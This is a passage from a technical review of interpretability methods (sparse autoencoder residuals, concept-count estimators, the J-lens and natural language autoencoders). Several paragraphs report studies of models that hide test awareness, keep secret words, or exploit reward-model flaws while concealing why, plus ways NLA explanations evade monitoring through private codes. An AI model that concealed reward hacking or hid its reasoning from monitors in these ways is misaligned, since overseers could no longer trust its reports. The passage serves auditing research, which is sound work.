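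The graphs also omit information that the error nodes don't capture. *Circuit Tracing* holds the attention patterns fixed, so its graphs don't explain why the model attended to one token and not another. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* keeps only the 7,500 most influential latents for each graph.

Error nodes also cause a problem when researchers use a graph to predict the effect of an intervention, because the intervention changes the real residual too. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tested this on 4,893 interventions, each on a single latent. Predictions that combined the exact new strengths of the affected latents with the old residual missed the true change in the output by an average of 0.27 logits, the raw scores from which a model computes probabilities. Predictions that used an ordinary graph's approximate strengths missed by only 0.15.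 The real residual shifts as latents switch on and off and partly cancels their effect, which the old residual leaves out. The test covered one pair of SAEs and one task, so the size of the problem elsewhere is unknown.

### Completeness of a concept list

For a list of concepts, completeness means something else. Yeh and colleagues proposed a score in 2020 that compares a classifier's normal accuracy with its accuracy when it has only the concept scores to work from. A small trained network turns the concept scores back into an activation, and the rest of the classifier makes its prediction from that:

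completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

With ten equally common classes, random guessing is right 10% of the time. If the classifier is normally right 90% of the time and predictions from the concept scores are right 70% of the time, completeness is (70 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 75%. The score is useful for deciding whether a list needs more entries, because adding a concept that the list already covers hardly changes the score.

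Concepts can get a high completeness score even if their names are wrong. Suppose an activation has 512 entries and the list contains 512 random directions. If each concept score is the activation's projection onto a direction, the scores determine the activation completely, and a good enough network could reach a completeness of 100%. The list therefore needs to be compared with a random list of the same length. Leakage can inflate completeness in the same way. A concept that matters for only one class in a thousand barely affects the completeness score.

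Where labels exist, one can instead count how many known concepts have a latent that detects them. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 159 classes from existing map products to do this for AlphaEarth, which turns satellite observations into vectors. A class counted as covered if some latent detected it with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50. The SAEs covered between 111 and 146 classes, while the entries of the original vector covered 151.

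The SAEs may not have lost those classes entirely, because the 0.60 threshold is hard for sparse latents to reach. A latent that fires on 15% of a class and on nothing else scores only 0.575, while an entry of the original vector has a value for every place and can reach 0.60 through a weak correlation. The count is therefore better evidence about single latents than about what the whole dictionary expresses.

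Researchers can also overestimate coverage if they match latents to concepts by direction alone. Shi and colleagues describe a simulation by Bal in which each of 22 known concepts had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.90. In a well-trained dictionary, 2 of those latents never activated when their concept was present, and in a degraded one, up to 17 never did.

### What the residual is made of

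Engels and colleagues made the first detailed study of the residual. They took published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and collected about 247,000 activations from the Pile, skipping the first 200 tokens of each text because those are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. They tried to predict each residual from the activation it came from, fitting on 150,000 activations and testing on the rest.

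The first prediction was of the whole residual, using a linear map:

x − x̂ ≈ Bx + a

In the (3, 4, 2) example, the residual is (0, 0, 2), and a linear map that keeps the third number and sets the others to zero produces it exactly. If an SAE lacks a concept that has its own direction, a linear map can often recover what is missing. Other errors are harder to predict this way, such as those from a latent that switches off just below its threshold.

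The map explained between 15 and 72% of the variance in the residual, depending on the SAE, a range that Engels and colleagues summarize as about half. It explained less for wider dictionaries and for those with more active latents. SAE reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations, by about 10% here, but the map was not just correcting for that. If it had been, the cosine similarity between its predictions and the activations would have been close to 1, but it was only about 0.5.

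The figure of "about half" is an average over the entries of the residual that weights each entry equally, so it can differ from the share of total variance explained. Suppose a residual has two entries with variances of 1 and 9, and the map explains 90% of the first and 10% of the second. The average is 50%, but the map explains only 1.8 of the total variance of 10, or 18%.

The second prediction used a linear probe to estimate the residual's squared length, and it explained 70 to 95% of the variance across all the SAEs. This is to be expected if residuals consist mainly of missing concepts. Suppose an SAE lacks two perpendicular concepts that always appear with strengths 2 and 3. The squared length of the residual is 4 when only the first is present, 9 when only the second is, and 13 when both are. Twice the first strength plus three times the second equals the squared length in each case,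 so a linear probe can predict it exactly.

Large dictionaries also had high reconstruction error on the same tokens as small ones. Someone with a small SAE can therefore predict fairly well which tokens a larger one will reconstruct poorly, without having to train the larger one.

The linear map divides the residual into a linear error, Bx + a, and a nonlinear error, which is whatever remains. Nonlinear FVU is the fraction of the activation's variance that stays unexplained after adding the linear error to the reconstruction:

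nonlinear FVU = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx + a)

where R² is the fraction of variance explained. In middle layers of both Gemma models, this stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active latents was about the same. Total FVU fell, so the improvement came from the linear part. At some other layers the nonlinear part also fell somewhat.

This is the basis for the argument that missing concepts are in the linear part. A wider dictionary learns concepts that a narrower one lacked. If only the linear error shrinks when that happens, the concepts must have been there. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve as

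FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 · m^(−0.317)

for a dictionary with m latents. At 16,384 latents, the curve gives about 31% unexplained, and at a million about 22%. It never falls below 18.6%. On this reading, concepts that a wider SAE could learn account for about 12 of the 31 percentage points at the smaller size. The floor is an extrapolation beyond any dictionary that anyone has trained on that layer.

The argument relies on a model of the activation with three sources of error: concepts the SAE hasn't learned yet, a dense component that no sparse dictionary can express, and mistakes the SAE introduces. It assumes that the SAE learns the most common concepts first, and that a linear map can separate the missing concepts from the learned ones but can't predict the SAE's mistakes.

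Engels and colleagues tested these assumptions on artificial activations whose concepts they knew. When they used an SAE's own reconstructions as the data, their estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the amount of noise they had added to imitate it, and their estimate of the introduced mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the amount added to imitate those. When they built the data from 100,000 random directions, the method failed even without noise. Real concepts are probably more like an SAE's latents than like random directions, but nobody knows whether they are similar enough for the method to work.

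Other tests did find small differences between the two parts. An SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. But the SAE still explained 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, so that part has some structure and should not be treated as free of concepts.

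Neither part of the error should be ignored as noise, because adding either one back to the reconstruction restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. Searching for better strengths for the same directions lowered the total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by 3 to 5% but left nonlinear FVU almost unchanged.

Later results are mostly consistent with the argument but don't settle it. O'Neill and colleagues applied the same method to their medical SAEs and found that a linear map predicted less of the residual than it did for Gemma Scope, as expected if training on relevant text moves missing concepts out of the linear error and into the dictionary. Gao and colleagues also needed a constant term to fit their curves. They attribute this to something close to unstructured noise in the activations, which an SAE can hardly learn by getting wider.

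The linear error may also shrink partly because extra latents cover curves more finely, as in Michaud and colleagues' simulations, without adding any new concept. Shi and colleagues accept the measurements but call the division into three sources a proposed explanation. An auditor who finds a large linear error has good reason to try a better dictionary, but a small error is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

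### Counting what nobody has found

The residual measures how much variance a dictionary leaves unexplained, but not how many concepts it is missing. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they have caught. Two of their methods could in principle be applied to dictionaries, but no published study appears to have done this. The calculations below only illustrate how these methods would work.

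The Good-Turing estimator predicts how many new things the next sample will contain. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, study the version in which each sample can contain many things at once, as a dictionary does. If K₁ is the number of things that have turned up in exactly one of n samples, the estimate is

expected new things in the next sample = K₁ / n

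Suppose three SAEs trained with different seeds find concepts A, B and C; A, B and D; and A, C and E. Only D and E appear in just one SAE, so a fourth SAE should add about 2/3 of a new concept (two concepts divided by three SAEs).

If a concept has probability p of getting a latent in any one run, the chance that n runs miss it and the next finds it is p(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that exactly one of n + 1 runs finds it is n + 1 times as large. Summing over all concepts shows that the expected number of new ones is the expected number of singletons in n + 1 runs, divided by n + 1. The estimator uses singletons from the n existing runs instead, which makes it slightly too high on average.

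Paulo and Belrose's nine Pythia SAEs had 32,768 latents each. If about 35% of the latents in each are unique to it, K₁ is about 103,000, and a tenth SAE should contain about 11,500 latents absent from the first nine. With so few runs, the estimate is rough. Ayed and colleagues prove an error bound that allows a typical error of about 3,600 here, but it assumes that each concept gets a latent independently of the others, whereas latents in an SAE compete for a limited number of places.

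The estimate might help someone decide whether to train another dictionary, but the 11,500 new latents may not all be new concepts. When Paulo and Belrose added seeds one at a time, the share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. If that trend continued, every new run would add new latents. A finite list of concepts couldn't produce this, so some of the unmatched latents are probably different ways of dividing up the same information.

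Gerasimov and colleagues provide more evidence for that view. Their estimate of how likely each latent is to reappear in another run is the published method most similar to these. They built a dictionary from the latents least likely to reappear and trained it briefly. It explained less variance than a dictionary given the same training from random weights.

Capture-recapture estimates a total. An ecologist marks n₁ animals, releases them, later catches n₂ and finds that m of those have marks. If every animal is equally easy to catch, the marked share of the second catch should match the marked share of the population, so

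N = n₁ · n₂ / m

When two dictionaries are compared, a match between latents serves as the mark. In the Llama comparison, each dictionary has 131,072 latents and 30% of them are shared, so m is about 39,300 and N is about 437,000. Taken at face value, this estimate would mean that each dictionary contains 30% of everything there is to find.

That number could be much too low or much too high. SAEs trained with different seeds all tend to find frequent concepts, which lowers the estimate. Suppose a model has 100 common concepts that every dictionary finds and 900 rare ones that each dictionary has a 10% chance of finding. Two dictionaries would then have about 190 concepts each and share about 109, so the estimate would be 190²/109, or about 331, when the true number is 1,000.

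Splitting raises the estimate. Suppose a model has 100 concepts, and two dictionaries both represent 80 of them with a single latent each. Both dictionaries split each of the other 20 concepts into three latents, but they split them differently, so none of those latents match. Each dictionary then has 140 latents, 80 of them shared, and the estimate is 140²/80, or 245.

The result also depends on settings that have nothing to do with the model. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of latents were stable across seeds with 64 active latents, about 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. If we used those shares as the overlap, the estimated total would be 1.6 times the dictionary's width with 64 active latents, 1.8 times with 128, and enormous with 256. But the number of concepts in the network can't depend on how many latents an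 SAE may use at once.

Separate estimates for common and rare latents would reduce the bias from frequency, but probably not by enough. In the same study, a classifier using six statistics from a single run distinguished stable latents from unstable ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.87. Frequency alone gave 0.61, so factors other than frequency seem to account for most of what makes a latent hard to find again.

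Neither method can count a concept that no such dictionary can express. If the training text contains no harmful requests, no seed will produce a latent for them, and the concept will affect neither the number of singletons nor the overlap. Both methods also miss anything in the dense part of the activation, so an auditor should not report a total from either one as the number of concepts in a model.

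### A procedure for auditing one behaviour

An auditor usually needs to know whether an explanation omits something that matters for a particular behaviour. This is easier to measure than the number of missing concepts. The following procedure combines the measures above, using refusal as an example.

1. Choose a number that captures the behaviour, such as the log-odds that the model refuses. Collect inputs like those the model will meet in use, including matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Set some aside for testing.

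2. Compute FVU on these inputs and not on the text used to train the dictionary. Repeat it without the direction of largest variance, and again for only the tokens where the model settles on its response.

3. Replace the activations with their reconstructions and measure the behaviour again. If b is the behaviour with the original activations, b̂ with reconstructions and b₀ with the average activation, the share that survives is (b̂ − b₀) / (b − b₀).

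4. Check how much of the relevant direction is in the residual. With the refusal direction r and its rebuilt version r̂, computed as in the refusal study, the missing share is ‖r − r̂‖² / ‖r‖².

5. Swap residuals within the pairs. Keep the reconstruction from the harmless request, add the residual from the harmful one, and see whether the model starts to refuse. As a control, use the residual from another harmless request.

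6. Repeat the measurements with a second dictionary, preferably trained on different text, and with one whose directions are random.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers for a set of 500 harmful requests.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Variance explained | 92% |
| Variance explained without the largest direction | 71% |
| Loss recovered, relative to zeros | 98% |
| Log-odds of refusal: original, reconstructed, average activation | 4, 1, −2 |
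| Share of refusal that survives | 50% |
| Share of the refusal direction missing | 45% |

The dictionary captures only half of the effect on refusal, although it looks excellent in the first and third rows. An explanation based only on its latents should therefore not be presented as an account of why the model refuses.

The fifth step guards against a mistake in the third. A reconstruction might weaken refusal because it damages the activation in general, even if the residual contains nothing about harmful requests. If the harmful request's residual makes the model refuse a harmless request, and the control residual doesn't, the harmful request's residual must carry information that affects refusal. A negative result is less conclusive, because the information may affect refusal only in combination with latents that the harmless request doesn't activate.

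If the residual does matter, it makes sense to examine its linear part next. The auditor can fit the linear map on the collected inputs, add only the linear error back to the reconstruction, and measure refusal again. If most of the refusal returns, extra latents trained on the residual from these inputs may be able to express what was missing. If it doesn't, the auditor should report the size of the unexplained effect and the inputs used to measure it, rather than choose the nearest latent as an explanation.

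## Explanations supplied by another pretrained model

Researchers can use a pretrained model to describe a neuron or an activation without labelling anything themselves, and the model's vocabulary is far larger than that of any hand-labelled list. But the describing model can only report distinctions that it makes itself, and it usually produces a fluent description whether or not that description is a good one.

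### Naming a neuron or a direction

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network for images and another for text. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images so that an image and a fitting caption get similar vectors. To name a neuron in another image network, researchers need only a set of unlabelled images and a long list of words. They record how strongly the neuron fires on each image and use CLIP to score how well each word fits each image. They then give the neuron the word whose scores rise and fall most closely with its activity. If they want to name a direction in CLIP's vector space instead, they can compare it directly with the words' vectors.

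This procedure fails when CLIP can't make the distinction that the neuron makes. The numbers below are invented.

| Image | Neuron | CLIP score for "seven" | CLIP score for "handwritten digit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 7 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Handwritten 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Dog | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Car | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The neuron detects sevens. Both words have the same correlation with its activity, about 0.58, because CLIP gives both digits the same scores. The method may therefore name the neuron "handwritten digit", and a longer word list won't help. CLIP is known to be weak at recognizing handwritten digits. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford and colleagues found that, without training examples from the standard MNIST collection, CLIP recognized only 88% of its digits. A simple linear classifier on the raw pixels did better.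 The 88% figure measures CLIP's own recognition, not how often neuron names are wrong.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) do something similar for SAE latents in language models. They insert a latent's direction into a middle layer of a Gemma 3 model and train the later layers to write a description of it. They give the model no examples of text that activates the latent. Descriptions from the best version, with 27 billion parameters, agreed with reference descriptions for 52.3% of 1,000 unseen latents. At a late layer of the model with 1 billion parameters, agreement was only 5.5%.

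Language models wrote the references after reading the text that most strongly activated each latent, so a description can match its reference and still be wrong. Meng and colleagues also trained and tested only on latents whose reference descriptions scored well for coherence and specificity. A latent for something English cannot express briefly would probably fail this filter. The describing model would then not be trained on such latents, and the test results would not include its failures on them.

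### Reading activations through output tokens

A language model has its own ready-made vocabulary, the tokens it can produce. At the last layer, the model multiplies its activation by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token. The logit lens, an older technique, applies the same matrix to the activation at an earlier layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. This works only if the earlier layer uses roughly the same directions as the last one.

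The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for changes of direction between layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), from Anthropic, defines it with the matrix

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activation at the layer being read, and the derivative measures how a small change in h alters the last layer's activation, at the same token or a later one. The average runs over token positions in 1,000 prompts. The score for each token is then

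lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose an early layer represents "dog" as (1, 0), later layers turn this into (0, 1), and the row of W for the token "dog" is (0, 1). The logit lens gives "dog" a score of 0, because it compares (1, 0) with (0, 1). The J-lens applies the rotation first and gives it a score of 1.

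The J-lens can find words that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they show the next word of output instead. Gurnee and colleagues swapped J-lens word directions in the experiment where a small part of the activation controlled the answer.

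A concept without its own token can appear only through the tokens it makes more likely. The direction for incomplete requests, which is distinct from other kinds of refusal, may represent one such concept. If it raises the scores of "missing", "which" and "unclear" by 1 each, while the topic of the conversation raises "recipe" by 3, then "recipe" tops the list. Someone who reads further might wrongly conclude that the recipe is missing an ingredient. The researchers describe extensions for words and phrases of several tokens, but someone still has to propose the phrases.

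A model has more tokens than its activations have dimensions, so some combination of token directions can usually reproduce any activation, including one for a concept that no single token names. But a combination of several hundred tokens is too complicated to read as a description. Averaging over contexts can also hide a concept. If a direction makes "yes" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero, so the lens shows no effect even though the model uses the direction in every context.

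*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* replicated the main claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. It also gives preliminary evidence that Chinese characters meaning "what does this mean" become active on ambiguous sentences and affect how the model processes them. If so, a token can stand for a fairly abstract state that has no single English word, but a reader looking only for English words would miss it.

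A lens can also score well without revealing anything. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that a lens can do well on ranking measures just by predicting common tokens such as commas. Keeping only the strongest J-lens values put the lens ahead at 7 of 11 layers, but only nine different tokens ranked first across all the prompts, and all were filler.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

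A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses whole sentences instead of a list of words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to explain. One copy, the activation verbalizer, receives an activation at the point where a word's vector would normally enter, along with a fixed prompt asking for a description. It writes four or five short passages, up to about 500 tokens in all. The other copy, the activation reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the text and estimates the activation. Training lowers the average of

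loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's text and R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. Nothing in this formula refers to whether z is true or readable.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the activation from the text. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because it samples words one at a time and gradients can't pass through the sampling. Its reward for each text is the negative of the reconstruction error, so training makes it more likely to write texts that lead to low error.

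Untrained copies produce nonsense when they receive an activation instead of a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a supervised stage. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages of text and asked it to list the features that a language model would most likely use to predict the next words. They then trained the verbalizer to write these lists from activations, and the reconstructor to recover activations from the lists. After this stage the pair typically explained 30 to 40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 60 and 80%. A penalty during reinforcement learning limits how far the verbalizer's wording drifts.

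A method with no fixed word list can still borrow its vocabulary from another model. The verbalizer starts out with Claude's ideas about what a language model represents when it processes a text, and it still writes in Claude's style of short paragraphs with topic headings at the end of training. The researchers accept that the lists introduce unknown biases.

### What Anthropic found

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The verbalizer's text for the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit", which suggests that the model had chosen its rhyme before writing the second line. To test this, they changed the rabbit words in the text to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. When they added it at sufficient strength, the model stopped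 ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The method worked about half the time. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

Another case is more convincing because the confirmation came from outside the method. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. References to that language appeared in the verbalizer's texts long before the model used it, and before the prompt gave any plausible reason to expect it. The researchers suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English while their responses had not, and they later found such training data.

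They also used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized a test without mentioning it. They sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the NLA's text for any of them referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote about being tested. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions were counted, and both were about designing evaluations. As expected, the measure fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic.

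Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and real use. They point out that a representation of "this prompt looks artificial" would respond to the same changes as a belief about being tested. Describing the activations in English means choosing one of the two, but the experiments don't show which is right.

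Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the method's main weakness, which is that the texts contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Statements were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat throughout training, although reconstruction kept improving.

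They also warn that the verbalizer is a full language model and could infer things that the activation does not contain. The verbalizer may also be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger might be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it. The choice of layer also matters because each NLA reads only one. Each activation produces around 500 tokens of text, so reading more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript becomes impractical.

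### How false sentences survive training

Suppose the variance of an activation comes from three independent sources: 80% from the topic of the text, 19% from its tone, and 1% from which king it mentions. A description with the right topic and tone but no king allows a reconstruction that explains 99% of the variance. If the description names a king at random and the reconstructor treats the name as correct, the expected error from that source doubles, and the reconstruction explains 98%. Inventing a king thus lowers the score by one percentage point, or not at all if the reconstructor has learned to ignore the names of kings.

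A false statement can also help the reconstruction. If an explanation names the wrong king of a dynasty, the reconstructor can still infer which dynasty the text is about. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual statements, removing true ones hurt the reconstruction most, but removing false statements related to the passage hurt it more than removing unrelated ones. Both effects were noisy, so reconstruction error is a poor way to check whether any single statement is true.

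Šekrst and Geld argue that statements about what an activation is for are even less constrained. For example, a description might say that an activation "responds to words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately', because the model has decided to soften bad news". The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from the words "sorry" and "unfortunately" alone. If so, deleting the explanation about softening bad news, or replacing it with a false one that has a similar effect on the reconstruction, would not change the score. Testing the explanation requires an intervention, such as changing the activation and checking whether the model becomes blunter.

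The edits to the couplet are interventions, and they show that the word "rabbit" corresponded to a direction that affected the rhyme. But they test only the words the researchers changed. The rest of the text also described a request for help with a poem and a line about painting in a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt.

### Testing individual claims

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested 1,517 specific claims written by a publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. Dingeto replaced each claim with a false alternative, left the rest of the text unchanged, and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. A claim counted as grounded if reconstruction quality fell by more than a set threshold. The reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, yet only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at the middle threshold and 4.2% at the most lenient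 one.

Some of that 98% may still be true, since a claim can be true of the text without affecting the reconstruction. The test also misses some claims that do matter. In a related check on a topic known to be in the activation, it detected the topic only 28% of the time. The comparison between general and specific content is more reliable. The reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, and probes recovered the general subject of a text about three times as accurately as specific facts. Much of the missing detail was probably never in the activation, so the verbalizer had to invent it or leave it out.

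In a small artificial setting where the true content of every activation was known, all five pairs trained in the standard way developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. For example, a verbalizer might consistently write "mirror" for an object that was not a mirror. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer, the share of these coded claims that counted as grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.

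The larger NLAs show little sign of such codes so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French lowered the explained variance only slightly. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, had an outside model reword the texts and found that this did a median of only 2.1% as much damage as substituting a text about a different activation.

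Denamganaï then tested whether an explanation can be used to tell true accounts from false ones, using one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and activations from 40 conversations. The study used the reconstructor in place of a human monitor. The reconstructor turned each candidate account into an activation, and the account whose activation was closest to the real one was selected. This gives the method an advantage, because a human monitor never sees the real activation.

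The correct account won all 320 comparisons when the rival accounts described other conversations. When the rivals were fluent edits of the correct account with one, two or four claims falsified, it won between 56 and 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. With a single false claim, it won 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47.1 to 72.8%). One edit changed only "trademark" to "copyright".

The geometry explains the gap. The reconstruction misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves the reconstruction by only 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost perpendicular to the existing error. If we treat these angles as distances on a flat surface, the new error is √(22² + 1.6²), or about 22.06 degrees. The measured averages are similar.

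| Replacement for the original text | Added error |
|---|---|
| One false claim | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase, all claims preserved | 1.78° |
| Text about another activation | 23.86° |

On average, a true description in slightly different words scored worse than a false one in the same words. The reconstruction score is therefore a better guide to how two descriptions are worded than to which one is true.

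An important weakness of the study is that it assumes the verbalizer's original text is true, although verbalizers often get details wrong. If the original claim was already false, both versions are false, and even a perfect judge would have to guess. If 80% of the changed claims were like this, a perfect judge would pick the original in all of the remaining 20% and half of the 80%, which gives the 60% that the study found. A share that high seems unlikely, but the study doesn't measure it. The tests also cover only claims about the conversation, which a monitor could check by reading it, and not claims about what the model intends, which are harder to check and matter more.

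One possible fix is to change the model being explained. Dingeto trained models to keep chosen content easy for a linear probe to read. In the artificial setting, the verbalizers then described that content correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, new probes read the content well, but the verbalizer described it correctly only 44 to 46% of the time. Someone also has to choose the content in advance, so this fix has the same limits as a hand-written concept list.

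### Better training and longer training

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) designed tests closer to what an auditor needs. Some check whether the verbalizer's texts reveal things that Qwen3-8B represents but can't reliably report, such as the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from the verbalizer's texts about a few activations than from the essay itself. Another test uses questions that the model got wrong. The task is to determine whether a misleading hint caused the mistake, which the researchers could check by removing the hint.

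Their improved NLA reads activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a learned summary of earlier positions in the text. In a short final training stage, a language model also rewards true statements about the text and penalizes false ones. It beat the standard NLA on most of the tests, and the final stage made its statements substantially more accurate. Training with this reward for longer made its statements vague, presumably because a vague statement is less likely to be false.

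Reading more layers matters because a concept may be much clearer at some layers than at others. The researchers used versions of Qwen3-8B trained to keep a secret word. For six of these words, including "snow" and "ship", the standard NLA revealed the word more reliably from an early layer's activation than from layer 24, the only layer it had been trained on. An auditor who ran it only on layer 24 could easily have missed the word.

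Every test score rose during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, some kept rising, others levelled off, and the scores for identifying a book's historical period and naming the method behind a mathematical answer fell. Reconstruction kept improving throughout. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer has limited space and gradually replaces information useful to an auditor with information more useful for reconstruction. The scores for hint influence and for the age of a blog's author did not respond to longer training or the new design, perhaps because the activations contain little information about either.

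Someone who uses explained variance to decide when to stop training would therefore pick an NLA that is worse at some auditing tasks. This is a new way for a concept to go missing, since the activation contains it, English has words for it, and an earlier version of the same verbalizer mentioned it.

### Teaching new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that the right words for a model's concepts often don't exist, although all these methods assume they do. People and models categorize the world differently, so a direction that resembles "sentiment" is probably not quite what people mean by the word. Calling it "sentiment" encourages researchers to stop looking for the differences. Hewitt and colleagues recommend giving such a concept a new word, which people can then learn to use and combine with ordinary language.

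To show how this could work, they added a word to the vocabulary of a Gemma model and trained only the vector for that word. They used prompts containing the word, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Because nothing else in the model changed, it behaved as before when the word was absent.

In the first experiment, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". Gemma never met the length limits in the test instructions when they used "ensure", but met them much more often when they used the new word. In the second experiment, a new word stood for variety, and Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without the new word, it nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its average chance of hitting the right number within 100 guesses was only about 20%, whereas random guessing reaches 69% within 10. Adding the new word made the guesses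 much more varied and raised the success rate considerably.

These experiments are better evidence about controlling models than about the limits of English. The instruction "at least 600 words" is clear to a person, but Gemma didn't follow it. In both cases people taught the model a human concept, whereas interpretation requires people to learn concepts from the model.

In a third experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for whatever Gemma rated as a good response. Asking for "extremely good" responses in this sense produced answers that Gemma rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. The word evidently captures part of Gemma's preference, and it works with "not". But a person can't learn what that preference is from the word alone. They have to read many responses and work out what the good ones have in common, much like naming a latent from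 the texts that activate it.

### Concepts that resist translation

The strongest examples of alien concepts, which a model uses and people lack, come from games. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and went on to win the game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo recognized a general pattern that people had never noticed and still haven't identified. This is a guess, since the move could also have come from searching further ahead with familiar concepts.

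Chess provides better evidence. In 2023 Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess, and taught them to four world-class grandmasters by showing the players positions and the moves AlphaZero chose. So even the best human players can learn a concept that is new to them and that nobody has a word for. But Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that could be taught, so their success can't show how many others people would be unable to learn.

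Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conjecture that people could always understand whatever lets a network handle new inputs. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless this is true, which is a reason to hope the conjecture holds but not evidence that it does. The conjecture is compatible with the case for new words, because people may be able to understand a concept only after being taught it.

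One reply to Hewitt and colleagues is that a concept without a word can still have a description. English has no word for "the user has left out something that the model needs", but the phrase is easy to understand. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a description may exist for any concept, but object that a long one is hard to reuse. For example, it would be awkward to discuss houseboats if people had to define a house every time.

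The best evidence for the reply comes from an audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. They tested a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score responses during training. The model had learned about the flaws from invented documents, and it exploited them while hiding the reason. An SAE trained on general text had a latent for chocolate in recipes, one of the model's odd habits, but none for exploiting reward models. An NLA trained on the same kind of text described the habits as "known reward model biases". Automated auditors using the NLA could identify the cause without access to the model's training data.

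Here sentences expressed a concept that the dictionary lacked. It was still a human concept, which the model had learned from English documents. The verbalizer began as a copy of that model, so it had already learned the relevant phrases. The historical periods and native languages in Bazzani and Mossing's tests are ordinary human categories too. These results show that free text can fill gaps in a dictionary, but not whether it can express something that no person has described.

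The 20 to 40% of variance that Anthropic's NLAs fail to reconstruct may contain concepts that can't be put into words, noise, or details that didn't fit into 500 tokens, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

A direct test would start from a direction that reliably changes a model's behaviour in a way nobody has been able to name. One group of people would read an NLA's description of the direction, and another would study examples of its effects, as the grandmasters did. Both groups would then predict what it does to new inputs. If the first group did as well as the second, sentences would be enough to convey that concept. If the first group did no better than chance while the second succeeded, the concept would be learnable, but the NLA's description would have failed to convey it.

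## Detection tasks and audits that depend on missing concepts

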